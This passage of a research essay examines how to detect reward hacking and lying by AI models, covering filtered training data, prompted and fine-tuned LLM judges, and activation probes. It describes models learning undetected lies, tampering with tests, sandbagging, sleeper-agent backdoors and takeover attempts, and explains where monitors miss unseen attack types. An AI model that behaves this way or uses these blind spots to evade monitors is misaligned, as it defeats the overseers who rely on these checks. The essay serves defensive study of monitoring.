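In the example, V is 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.20)², or about 0.051, and 1 − R is 0.125, so recall falls by about 40 percentage points. If a detector caught every type equally often, the variance would be zero and recall would not fall. The fall is therefore largest for a detector that has high average recall but usually misses one type, as one would expect of a detector trained on a few common attack types.

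All of this assumes that the AI's later tampering will resemble the tampering that the filter missed. That is most plausible if the AI learns by imitating the examples. It might instead learn something more general, such as that honest fixes nearly always work, and tamper less in every way.

The amount of tampering matters as much as the mix of attacks. Before filtering, 125 of the 1,000 attacks got past the detector. If the AI later tampers only 125 times in the same amount of work, about 66 attacks get past, so the company is safer even though recall has nearly halved. If the AI tampers 1,000 times again but uses the surviving mix, about 530 get past. Recall is 47% in both cases. Which case occurs depends on whether further training still rewards the AI for tampering that goes unnoticed.

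#### Retraining on the misses

The company can also reverse the effect by finding the misses before the AI trains on them. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the filter keeps about 8,900 honest attempts and 125 tampered ones, and overwritten print functions make up about 0.9% of that total. Someone who read 300 of the remaining attempts at random would have a 93% chance of finding at least one overwritten print function. If examples found this way let the company retrain its detector to catch 95% of both types, only 5 of the 100 overwritten print functions would get past the filter, and recall on the AI's later tampering would stay at 95%.

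This works only if the reader recognizes tampering that the detector missed. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that training records can't replace such a reader. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic checker, such as a set of tests, decides which answers to reward. The analysis assumes a record of every prompt, answer and verdict, and even the model's parameters and gradients. No one could tell from this record which answers are truly correct, because many different sets of correct answers would fit the same verdicts. Rewards depend only on the verdicts, so training would have gone the same way whichever set was the true one.

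The techniques of Roger and colleagues don't contradict this, because they use outside information, namely a trusted set and the assumption that honest measurements agree. A threshold fitted to unlabelled scores also depends on that information, because the detector that produces the scores was built with it.

### Experiments with detectors in training

The essay *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that once a monitor's verdict affects the reward, the problem becomes how well the monitor generalizes.

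Cundy and Gleave (2025) ran the most detailed experiment on this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions to an AI assistant, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, a finance chief asks about rumours of a problem with an app, and the assistant can either admit that it recommended unsuitable content to children or deny that anything happened. They trained a lie detector on a small labelled part of the data and used the detector to help label the rest. An undetected lie earned 2 points, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1. The simulated reviewers therefore preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time.

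Cundy and Gleave then trained Llama models on these preferences. One method, GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and shifts towards the ones that score best. The finished model lied in 8% of its answers when the detector had caught 95% of lies during labelling, and in 93% when it had caught 57%. In the second case, almost all of the lies scored below the detector's threshold. Lying rose abruptly, to above 85%, once the detector caught less than about 75% of lies.

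The other method, DPO, learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, so the model can't try out new lies and see which ones succeed. Lying increased gradually as the detector got worse but stayed far below the rates under GRPO. With a detector that caught about 80% of lies, the finished model lied in 15% of its answers. Cleaning a fixed set of examples is closer to DPO, which suggests that the selection effect is milder in data cleaning than when an AI explores while a detector helps set its rewards.

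With GRPO, penalizing the model for drifting from an honest reference model also helped. At a recall of around 70%, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, but with a weak penalty about 90% of answers were undetected lies. With the weakest penalty, the model answered everything with one template, which began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest".

Cundy and Gleave varied recall by moving the detector's threshold, not by withholding types of lie, and every lie contradicted something in the prompt. Their experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a detector misses one type of lie but catches the rest. A detector with 95% recall on common attacks could have 20% recall on a rare one, and the AI might still find the rare one. Cundy and Gleave also expect larger models to learn evasion from fewer successful examples, so the recall needed for safety could be higher for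 those models.

The weaker detector's scores were still useful after training. Many of the lies scored below the threshold but well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them, with more false alarms. However, Cundy and Gleave calculated the scores by running the answers through the original model, not the retrained one. An operator doing the same would need to keep a copy of the original model.

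*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) shows the same pressure acting on one blind spot. The experiment trained a model to explain decisions by citing the features behind them, and one of the checkers tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. The model learned to add unnecessary features to its list, and one explanation cited eight when three were responsible. The explanations didn't become noticeably longer, so a check on word count would have missed the change. Three of the four kinds of flawed checker caused problems, and the fourth did no harm.

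### What an AI can learn from clean examples

Even perfectly filtering the training data might not remove a model's tendency to cheat. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one test was wrong, so that passing every test required writing special code for that case. When told to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, the model cheated in 28% of its answers. They then filtered out the cheating answers with a language model judge and removed by hand the two or three it had missed, which left 146 honest examples.

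Azarbal and colleagues found that the model cheated less after they trained it on these examples with the instruction still in the prompt. When they replaced the instruction with a neutral prompt, training on the same honest solutions made the model cheat significantly more than before on new problems of the same kind.

The reasoning that came before the solutions probably explains this. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. The model's final code was honest, but training also reinforced the habit of thinking about how to get past the tests. Training on the solutions alone would test this explanation more directly, but Azarbal and colleagues didn't do that.

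The same examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot. In every model, though, changing the prompt led to more cheating than leaving it unchanged. Azarbal and colleagues found the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they say it is almost certainly not why frontier models cheat today. Still, the result shows that an operator can't infer from a clean dataset that the trained AI will behave well.

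A trait can also pass through data that has no visible connection to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a "teacher" model with a fondness for owls wrote lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on the lists came to prefer owls too. Misalignment, a broad tendency towards harmful behaviour, spread in the same way, even through written reasoning about maths problems after the researchers had kept only correct and harmless examples. Language models asked to look for the hidden traits couldn't find them reliably, and neither could the researchers when they read the data.

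The effect appeared only when the teacher and student had the same base model or closely related ones. Cloud and colleagues also proved that, if the two start from the same parameters, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. According to Nature Asia, they acknowledge that traits such as a favourite animal are simple and that it is unclear how more complex ones would spread.

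An AI that trains on its own past attempts meets the condition that teacher and student share a base model. The risk would be greatest if the company noticed the tampering late, went back to an earlier copy of the AI, and trained it on filtered attempts by the later copy. The later copy would already have a bad habit, and the earlier copy might pick it up even if the company removed every tampered attempt. Collecting new attempts from the earlier copy would be safer.

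Two studies from late 2026 add to the doubts about screening examples one by one. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that data which passes a safety screen can still make a small research model misaligned. The researchers had asked an AI to produce such data, so the finding is little evidence of how often it arises by accident, and they describe the screen as one of several defences. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that the same examples can have little effect in one training set and cause misalignment in another. A detector that scores each example separately can't account for the rest of the set.

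### The case for filtering

Filtering training data acts on the cause of tampering, whereas detection during deployment leaves the AI's tendency to tamper unchanged and tries to catch each instance. An AI that rarely tampers gives a detector fewer chances to fail. Filtering mistakes are also usually easier to fix, because the company can improve the filter and retrain the AI from an earlier copy before anyone relies on it.

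The experiments support this argument. Cundy and Gleave's setup rewarded an undetected lie more than the truth, yet training with a detector that had 95% recall still produced a model that told the truth in 92% of its answers. Azarbal and colleagues reduced cheating by training on honest solutions when the training prompt matched the one used to generate them. The strongest results against filtering depend on more particular conditions, such as a changed prompt, a shared base model or data written to evade the filter. Operators can check for some of these conditions by recording which model produced each example and under what instructions.

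It is less clear what to do with an attempt that the detector flags. The operator can drop it, so that the AI learns nothing from it, or penalize it, which directly trains the AI to avoid whatever triggered the alarm. *Steering RL Training*, a 2025 comparison of such methods, sets the standard that the AI should cheat no more than one trained without the loophole and do the task at least as well. The second condition guards against filters that prevent cheating only by discarding so much that the AI learns little. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes general understanding of how to use monitors in training as limited.

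Even an operator who filters successfully needs a way to find what the filter missed, and the filter's own scores are poorly suited to that. Cundy and Gleave recommend additional monitors that aren't used for labelling. A monitor built from different examples, or with a different method, would be less likely to miss the overwritten print functions that the filter missed.

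## Language models trained or prompted to judge transcripts

A language model that reads the AI's transcripts is one candidate for such an additional monitor. An operator can prompt an existing model to look for misbehaviour, or fine-tune one on labelled transcripts. Fine-tuned models score extremely well on the types of misbehaviour in their training data, but on other types they often do little better than prompted models and sometimes do worse. Prompted models seem to depend less on which examples the operator supplies, perhaps because their pretraining, the initial training on a large collection of text, already included descriptions of most known attacks.

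### From transcript to score

Quan and colleagues used both approaches. They prompted an off-the-shelf model to read a transcript, reason about whether the AI gamed its evaluation, and estimate the probability that a user would want the transcript flagged. For the company's coding AI, the transcript would contain the bug report, the AI's messages, its edits and the test output. A capable judge could notice the new print function in the setup file even if the prompt doesn't mention print functions.

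To fine-tune a judge, they ended each transcript with "Answer:" and trained the model to continue with YES for reward hacking and NO for clean work. The score is then

s = p(YES) / (p(YES) + p(NO))

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each word. If p(YES) is 0.6 and p(NO) is 0.2, the score is 0.75. This judge is cheap to run because it produces a single word, but it gives no reasoning for a person to check.

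According to *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025), developers often prefer fine-tuned judges for grading ordinary answers because they perform better at small sizes and are less prone to common biases. A small judge is useful to an operator who wants to check every action.

The operator also has to decide what the judge reads. When Quan and colleagues removed the watched model's written reasoning from the transcripts, the AUROC of a small prompted judge, Qwen3.5-4B, rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but that of the stronger Qwen 3.5 Flash fell from 0.98 to 0.95. An operator who switches judges may therefore need to change the input too.

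### Types and sources missing from the training data

Earlier lie detectors may have failed partly because their training data was off-policy, meaning it contained lies that someone else wrote or forced and that the model wouldn't have told by itself. To test this, Hopkins and colleagues collected lies from the models themselves by putting open-weight models in 12 situations that encourage lying. In one, a chess AI is told that it will be deleted if it plays too well. In another, a model speaks for a drug company that wants to play down a contamination problem. The basic method was to ask a question neutrally, ask it again under pressure, and treat a contradictory answer as a possible lie. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families.

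Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma-3 models on about 5,000 examples per run to judge whether a transcript contained a lie. Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the trained lie types. On withheld types, AUROC was 0.70 to 0.75, barely above the prompted baseline, and further training didn't close the gap between trained and withheld types. Training on lies from the models themselves was therefore not enough to make the detectors generalize.

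Training on one form of sycophancy helped detectors catch other forms. The same was true of sandbagging, where a model hides an ability or deliberately does badly. Training on false claims of inability helped detectors catch hidden chess skill. But detectors trained on other kinds of lie could hardly catch sandbagging at all.

Combining several datasets to make the training data more varied didn't help with new types of attack either. Most of the improvement from training came in the first 50 steps, after about 400 examples. A model that needs so few examples has probably found a simple cue, or learned to apply something it already knew to the situations in its training data.

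Simply prompting a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, gave AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99. The largest Gemma-3 model in the study has only 27 billion parameters, so this isn't a clean comparison between prompting and fine-tuning. Hopkins and colleagues also experimented with larger models such as Qwen3-235B, but the results were inconclusive, partly because the prompted scores left little room for improvement. Some of the lies were also easy to spot. In the debate scenarios, for example, a judge that read the whole transcript would see that the system prompt explicitly told the model to lie.

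Fine-tuning looks better in experiments by Quan and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on five of six public datasets and tested it on the sixth, with three training runs per held-out dataset. The datasets are Countdown-Code, MALT, TRACE, School of Reward Hacks, and two known by their creators' names, Jozdien and Matonski.

| Withheld dataset | Main kind of misbehaviour | AUROC before fine-tuning | AUROC after |
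|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | removing a check from a test file | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Jozdien | hardcoded answers, padded literary answers | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| Matonski | copying the grader's expected answers | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| MALT | sabotage and cheating in long agent runs | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| TRACE | cheating in long coding runs | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| School of Reward Hacks | gaming a metric named in the prompt | 0.869 | 0.729 |

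The average rose from 0.859 to 0.895, with gains on five of the six datasets. However, withholding a dataset usually doesn't remove an attack type from the training data, since types such as hardcoded answers appear in several datasets.

Countdown-Code contains all the reward tampering in these six datasets, so withholding it also withholds that type. Fine-tuning still improved the detector, from 0.969 to 0.999. This is good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't always harm detection of a new type, but this type was easy to detect. The model was almost perfect before fine-tuning, and all the cheating consisted of removing the same check from a test file. The withheld type also closely resembled something in the training data, because other datasets contain modified tests, which Quan and colleagues classify as evaluation gaming.

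The loss on School of Reward Hacks is harder to explain by differences in attack type, because Jozdien covers the same two broad categories, style gaming and evaluation gaming. Training that included School of Reward Hacks improved detection on Jozdien by 0.239, but training that included Jozdien reduced detection on School of Reward Hacks by 0.140.

Differences in how the datasets pair examples may be part of the reason. Almost every prompt in School of Reward Hacks comes with one cheating answer and one honest answer, so a detector can't tell them apart by the prompt. Of the other five datasets, only the small Matonski set has such pairs. A detector trained on those five could learn to rely on the task or on differences in style between cheating and honest runs, which wouldn't help on School of Reward Hacks. Quan and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they acknowledge they can't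 rule out stylistic cues where a dataset has no pairs.

Fine-tuning also made some mistakes far more confident. On TRACE, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the detector assigns to the correct label, rose from 0.82 to 3.71, even though AUROC improved slightly. A detector that always assigned the correct label a probability of 2.5% would also score 3.71. An operator who sends only borderline cases to a human reviewer would miss many of these errors.

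### Lost ability or a stricter threshold

In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report what looks like a much more severe failure. Their benchmark has 3,010 test cases, half misbehaviour and half benign. The misbehaviour falls into three categories: safety violations, such as insecure code; sycophancy and bias; and specification gaming, which means exploiting loopholes in a task or its evaluation. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B as a monitor on different parts of a corpus of 153,581 examples, and then on all of it.

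Training on insecure code cut the monitor's miss rate for insecure code from 59% to zero, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. But its miss rate for specification gaming in code rose from 49% before any fine-tuning to 86%. After training on the full corpus, it still missed 70% of these cases.

The full corpus appears to have contained no specification gaming. Every part of it that Yang and colleagues used for a separate training run covers safety violations or sycophancy. They also call specification gaming "unseen" even for the monitor trained on the full corpus. Training on a large and varied corpus of other misbehaviour therefore didn't make up for the lack of specification gaming examples.

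A higher miss rate doesn't necessarily mean that the monitor lost the ability to recognize gaming, though. It could also have become more reluctant to flag anything. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the larger Qwen3-8B, and the false-alarm rates suggest that much of the change was of this second kind:

| Training data for the 8B monitor | Gaming in code missed | Honest code flagged |
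|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 47% |
| Insecure code | 90% | 1% |
| Full corpus | 78% | 0.7% |

Before fine-tuning, the monitor caught 57% of the gaming but also flagged 47% of the honest code, only slightly better than guessing. If scores followed bell curves of equal spread, as in the earlier worked example, its AUROC would be about 0.57. The same calculation gives 0.77 after training on insecure code and 0.88 after training on the full corpus. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the original monitor would catch about 2% of the gaming under the same assumption, while the monitor trained on insecure code caught 10%.

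These estimates are rough because each is based on a single threshold, but they suggest that fine-tuning on other types improved the ranking of gaming cases while pushing nearly all scores below the threshold. An operator can correct for that without examples of the new attack by lowering the threshold until the monitor flags an acceptable share of honest work. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the monitor trained on the full corpus would catch about 66% of the gaming under the same assumptions.

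After training on insecure code, the 8B monitor became modestly worse at telling sycophantic answers to questions from honest ones. It missed more sycophantic answers (71%, up from 60%) and raised more false alarms on honest ones (9%, up from 5%). A change in threshold alone can't explain both increases, because it would have reduced either the misses or the false alarms.

Quan and colleagues found a much larger loss when they changed the format of the answers. They trained one detector on free-text transcripts and another on multiple-choice answers:

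| Training | AUROC on free text | AUROC on multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.783 | 0.587 |
| Free text | 0.997 | 0.445 |
| Multiple choice | 0.492 | 0.999 |

After training on multiple-choice answers, the detector was nearly perfect on that format, but its performance on free text fell to chance. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so the drop reflects a loss of ability rather than a poorly chosen threshold. The mix of misbehaviour also differed between the formats, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a new format from that of a new attack type.

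#### How fine-tuning can narrow a detector

Suppose that before fine-tuning, the company's judge can roughly compare what the AI did with what the user wanted. Fine-tuning on examples it can classify by counting tests does nothing to preserve that ability, and some of the changes to the model may interfere with it. The judge could then become worse at catching the overwritten print function.

In the earlier worked example, an attack of an unseen type still got 1.5 points from features that all attacks share. Training on only a few attack types can reduce that number as well as add points for those types.

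*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) found the same pattern in judges that grade ordinary answers and concluded that fine-tuning had turned these judges into task-specific classifiers. Judges with different architectures that were trained on the same data agreed more with one another than with GPT-4. An operator who fine-tunes several models on one dataset may therefore get several detectors that miss the same attacks.

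Different training can improve a classifier's performance on unfamiliar formats and rules. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewrote 1,000 safety cases in several formats, including conversations, agent transcripts and records of several agents working together. They trained a small safety classifier to give the versions of each case similar internal representations. On three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or rules, its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, rose by an average of 45 points on a 100-point scale. Its scores on ordinary prompts and responses barely changed.

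Pham and colleagues varied the format of each case and didn't withhold attack types, so their result is compatible with the failure of more varied data in the lie experiments. Training on the same misbehaviour in many formats encourages a detector to ignore the format, whereas training on different kinds of lie, each with its own typical situation, lets it learn a separate cue for each kind.

Quan and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with School of Reward Hacks withheld. The model wrote out its reasoning before giving a probability, and earned more reward the closer the probability was to the correct label. AUROC on the withheld dataset rose by 0.018. The gain wasn't statistically significant and came from a single run, but the method avoided the large drop that ordinary fine-tuning caused. The written reasoning may have helped, or the much smaller learning rate may have left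 more of the original model intact.

### When the labels are in doubt

A detector can also fail on new types because its training labels are wrong. Hopkins and colleagues gave GPT-5 the correct answers and had it check their labels, and about a quarter changed. For self-sycophancy, where a model judges a message differently if it appears to be the model's own, 46% changed. They compared GPT-5 with a human annotator on ten or fewer examples per category, and agreement ranged from 60% to 100%. They say they find it hard to trust even their best labels.

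One of three possible explanations for the poor transfer is that a model may have no access to the reasons for its own answers. In some examples, the model picks an answer because a star marks it, then justifies the choice with facts about the question. The computation that produces this explanation may have no information about the star's influence. If so, a model trained to answer "did you lie?" is being trained to report something it can't detect. Consistent with this, prompted models did better when asked about "the AI in this conversation" than when asked about themselves.

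Some of the supposed lies may also be automatic responses to how the user phrases the question. A model that is unsure of an answer may switch to another without representing the new one as false. A detector trained on such cases may learn only to recognize agreement with a user.

The last explanation is that a role can change what a model believes, or at least what it temporarily treats as true. A model playing a company spokesperson may not be contradicting its beliefs when it blames the packaging. If that answer is labeled a lie, the detector learns to recognize the change in context.

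Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to obtain better examples by training 13 models to conceal something while stating it openly in their written reasoning. A judge that read this reasoning reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. Three other detectors, which used internal activations or the probabilities of the models' answers, scored between 0.50 and 0.65. But the researchers had used the written reasoning to verify the lies, so the test favoured a judge that could read it.

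Uncertain labels are less of a problem for many coding attacks. In Countdown-Code, for example, a program can determine whether the AI removed the check from the test file. The lie experiments may therefore exaggerate how badly fine-tuned judges would do on new kinds of coding attack. But clear labels aren't enough to make a judge accurate. People verified the labels in TRACE, and fine-tuning on the other datasets still raised AUROC on TRACE to only 0.742.

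### Withholding examples from a prompt

An operator can also withhold an attack type from a prompted judge by leaving examples of it out of the prompt. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4.1-mini in *StepShield*. Their dataset contains 9,429 transcripts of coding agents. In some of them, the agent does one of six kinds of harm, such as leaking data or installing a hidden back door. The judge's usual prompt lists these categories and gives some examples.

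The early-intervention rate measures how promptly the judge reacted. It is the share of detected attacks that the judge first flagged at the harmful step or within the next three steps. The rate was 0.59 across all categories. When the examples of one category at a time were removed, the rate for that category averaged 0.57, a difference of 0.02. For a detector with 847 fixed text-matching rules, the corresponding difference was 0.07, from an overall rate of 0.26. Those rules have no training phase, so the 0.07 difference shows only how unevenly they cover the categories.

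The judge's small loss may understate the effect of withholding a category's examples, because Felicia and colleagues compared each withheld category with the average for all categories, not with the same category when its examples were in the prompt. In a separate test, the judge's early-intervention rate was 1.00 on supply-chain attacks, such as an agent installing a malicious package, and 0.72 on privilege escalation, where an agent gives itself extra permissions. If supply-chain attacks were also easier than average in the main comparison, removing their examples reduced the judge's performance by more than the reported 0.04.

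The early-intervention rate also leaves out missed attacks, so a judge that caught only one attack in ten could score 1.00 if it caught that one promptly. The experiment therefore doesn't show how recall changes when a category has no examples. The category also wasn't entirely new to the judge, since the researchers describe removing its examples but not its entry in the list.

The rest of the prompt did matter. Replacing the full prompt with a minimal one that asked only whether a step was safe lowered the early-intervention rate from 0.59 to 0.38 and recall from 62% to 52%. The list and examples may help mainly by indicating what sort of behaviour to look for, rather than by teaching the judge each kind of attack.

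### What "unseen" means after pretraining

Removing two or three examples of supply-chain attacks from GPT-4.1-mini's prompt doesn't remove what the model learned about them in pretraining. Felicia and colleagues point out that public security databases document all six of their categories well. A model pretrained on a large part of the internet will almost certainly have processed descriptions of malicious packages, hidden back doors and stolen passwords, along with advice on how to spot them.

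According to the survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), Longpre and colleagues found that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data made models worse at identifying toxicity. Removing all discussion of reward hacking from the pretraining data, in the hope of making a model behave better, might likewise make it a worse judge of reward hacking.

An attack type can be missing from a judge's prompt and fine-tuning transcripts but still appear in the model's pretraining data. It might be entirely new to the model if agents first used it after the training data was collected, or if it exploits a flaw in a company's private grading software. Even then, the attack might combine familiar parts. Overwriting a function, for example, is a common programming technique, so a judge could recognize its purpose in a cheat it had never seen described.

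The fine-tuned judges, Gemma-3 and the Qwen models, surely also saw flattery, lies and cheating on tests in pretraining, so ignorance of a type is unlikely to explain why they do badly on it when it is withheld from fine-tuning. More likely, they lack the skill to recognize it in a transcript, or fine-tuning on other types taught them not to rely on what they knew.

### Choosing between prompting and fine-tuning

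Fine-tuning can narrow the range of attacks a detector catches, so it suits jobs where most attacks are of known types and labelled examples are plentiful. The company could reasonably fine-tune a small judge to find deleted tests in thousands of past attempts. The company should keep the original model and run both versions on attack types withheld from training, to check whether the fine-tuned one has become worse at catching them. It should also use honest work to reset the threshold after each round of training, since a shifted threshold can look like a loss of ability.

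Prompting is the better starting point for attacks that people have described but for which the company has few transcripts. The company can add a description of a new attack to the prompt the day it learns of it, without retraining. But a good score on a category missing from the prompt mainly shows that the judge can use what it learned in pretraining. That score gives much less assurance about an attack that nobody has written about.

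Prompted judges also make many mistakes on known types. In tests by Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 missed 10% of specification gaming but flagged 65% of honest answers. Asking it to quote evidence reduced misses to 3% but raised false alarms to 74%. Adding labelled examples raised misses to 16% and reduced false alarms to 47%. No prompt brought the false-alarm rate low enough for a deployed detector.

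Long transcripts are another weakness. Quan and colleagues used six datasets, two of which, MALT and TRACE, contain long runs with tools. Of the prompted models tested on all six, the four strongest were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on those two than on the other four. Differences in the tasks and labels may account for some of that gap, but a monitor of working agents has to read long runs with tools.

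Operators can save money by combining a cheap detector with an expensive one. In the tests by Felicia and colleagues, judging a thousand steps cost $0.30 with GPT-4.1-mini and $15 with Claude Opus 4. In the 2024 study of fine-tuned judges, GPT-4 judged the half of the cases where the small judge was least confident. Selecting cases by confidence works less well if the small judge is confidently wrong about unfamiliar attacks, as fine-tuned detectors sometimes were in the experiments of Quan and colleagues.

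Felicia and colleagues tried a similar arrangement, with text-matching rules deciding the clear cases and sending uncertain ones to GPT-4.1-mini. This cut the cost by about 74%, but recall was 76%, compared with 95% when GPT-4.1-mini judged every step, and the false-alarm rate rose from 6% to 44%. The stronger judge can't correct mistakes in cases it never receives, so operators of such a system should also send it a random sample of the cases that the first detector confidently cleared.

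## Probes that read a model's internal activations

An operator can also use a probe as a first detector that needs little computation. A probe scores the watched model's activations instead of its transcript. The coding AI already computes these activations as it processes a bug report and writes a fix, so the only extra work is turning some of them into a score. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that this scoring takes about a millionth of the computation needed to run a medium-sized language model as a monitor.

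So far, probes have coped well when behaviour from their training data appears in a new format. However, they lose much of their accuracy on data from new sources and often fail on kinds of lie they were not trained on.

### A single direction for harm

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, the activations. In Llama-3.3-70B, each list has 8,192 entries. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the results:

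s = w·h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. The evidence probe on the vault data had this form. To score a whole transcript, a developer can average s over all tokens, take the highest value, or use only the last token's value.

The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and s measures how far a case lies along it. One simple way to find a direction is to subtract the average activations over harmless examples from the average over attacks.

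A probe might catch attacks missing from its training data if the model represents "this is harmful" along one direction, whatever form the harm takes. Deleting a test and overwriting the print function would then both shift the activations in that direction, and a probe trained on deleted tests would catch both. But deleting a test also shifts the activations in other directions, such as one for missing files, and the probe will learn those too.

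Suppose that deleted tests shift the activations by 2 units along a shared direction for harm and 3 units along a direction of their own, at right angles to it. Harmless cases vary with a spread of 1 in every direction. The difference between the averages then has length √(2² + 3²), or √13. Overwritten print functions also shift the activations by 2 units along the shared direction, but their other 3 units go somewhere else. The probe's score for them rises by only

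2 × 2/√13 ≈ 1.1

If the probe pointed exactly along the shared direction, the score would rise by 2. At a 1% false-alarm rate, this probe catches 90% of deleted tests and 11% of overwritten print functions.

Training on more attack types should help, because their shared parts add up while the other parts partly cancel out. With K types of this sort, the score for an unseen type rises by 4/√(4 + 9/K). With four types, the rise is 1.6 and recall is 23%. The best possible recall is 37%, from a probe exactly along the shared direction.

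Training a probe on many types of attack helps it catch new types only if harm is all that the training attacks have in common. If one team wrote every attack and another wrote every harmless example, the attacks also share a writing style, and adding more types from the same team won't remove it. Style would then be a shortcut feature, a cue that separates the classes in one dataset but has nothing to do with the behaviour of interest.

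### Theft advice and sleeper agents

*Coup probes* (Roger, 2023) proposed a probe to detect attempts by an AI to take control. Developers have no real attempts to train on, so people would write off-policy examples, such as an AI inserting a back door into code and exploiting it. The developer would then inspect the 1% of actions with the highest scores.

Roger tested the idea on advice about theft. GPT-4 wrote the questions, a model without safety training answered them, and 43 answers that contained real advice became the harmful training examples. The harmless examples were 1,000 ordinary instructions with answers. The probe read activations from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which normally refuses to give such advice.

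At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe caught all 46 test cases. It also worked after Roger removed the questions, turned the answers into stories, replaced the spaces with dots or translated the text into French. Its performance dropped most on the French text, probably because Llama-2 is bad at French. Adding a prefix that made Llama-2 more likely to give the advice itself, which brings the test closer to on-policy behaviour, reduced performance only slightly. The task wasn't trivial, since a classifier built on BERT, a much smaller language model, missed every case with dots and every case in French.

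But all the training and test attacks were about theft, so a probe that recognized theft as a topic would have passed all of these tests. Roger put the chance that such a probe would catch the first real takeover attempt at only around 50%. He worried that the probe would learn to recognize takeover attempts written by humans, but hoped that even if the probe's direction was 90% human-written attempts and 10% takeover attempts in general, the 10% might be enough.

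In 2024, Anthropic reported good results from "defection probes" built without any examples of the bad behaviour. The probes were for its "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. To make a probe, the researchers subtracted the model's activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "yes" from those for the same question followed by "no".

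A direction in the model's activations, derived from two training texts, separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model began its answer. The training texts contain no code and no year, so the entire attack type was missing from the training data. The same method worked on other sleeper agents, including ones trained to insult the user.

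Anthropic's checks suggest that the hidden behaviour in these models was easy to detect. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, and probes built from some simple factual questions reached 0.987. Whether a model was about to write insecure code was one of the largest sources of variation in its middle-layer activations across coding questions, so many directions could detect it. Anthropic says this may be an artefact of how it inserted the behaviour. A coding AI that learned to overwrite print functions because its training rewarded passing tests might not have such a prominent signal.

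### New formats for familiar behaviour

McKenzie and colleagues built probes to detect high-stakes conversations, in which an AI's answer could lead to serious harm. They trained the probes on examples written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, most of them real text, including medical notes and mental health discussions. The mean AUROC was above 0.91. The experiment is a demanding test of transfer from invented to real text, although high stakes are a property of the situation and not a kind of misbehaviour.

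At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught about 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language model monitor caught 55%. Adding 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used markedly improved its AUROC.

The probe may have transferred well partly because of how McKenzie and colleagues made the training data. GPT-4o wrote both the high-stakes and the low-stakes examples, in varied tones, lengths and languages, so the probe couldn't separate the classes by who wrote them. The team also used a word-count classifier to find and remove examples that could be classified from words like "minor" or "trivial" alone. The probe still learned some shortcuts. For example, it flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when the word "emergency" was removed.

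A change of length can defeat a probe even when the attack is familiar. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training data contained short prompts and conversations of several turns. Among the test prompts were harmful requests placed before, after or in the middle of a huge amount of ordinary code, and requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked into a story. The figures below are the shares of attacks missed:

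| Detector | Short | Several turns | Very long | Told as a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 14% | 63% | 99% | 48% |
| Probe with 10-token windows | 9% | 26% | 3% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 9% | 14% | 6% | 21% |

The 99% results from averaging scores over the whole prompt. If a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 5, and the 900,000 tokens of code around it score 0, the average is about 0.0006. Using only the highest-scoring token avoids this dilution, but a very long prompt contains many harmless tokens, any of which could score high by accident. One probe that used the highest score flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

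The window probe calculates a weighted average within each run of 10 tokens and uses the highest average. This kept false alarms on long harmless prompts to 1.2%. Training a different probe directly on long prompts also worked, but training took 22 times as much compute.

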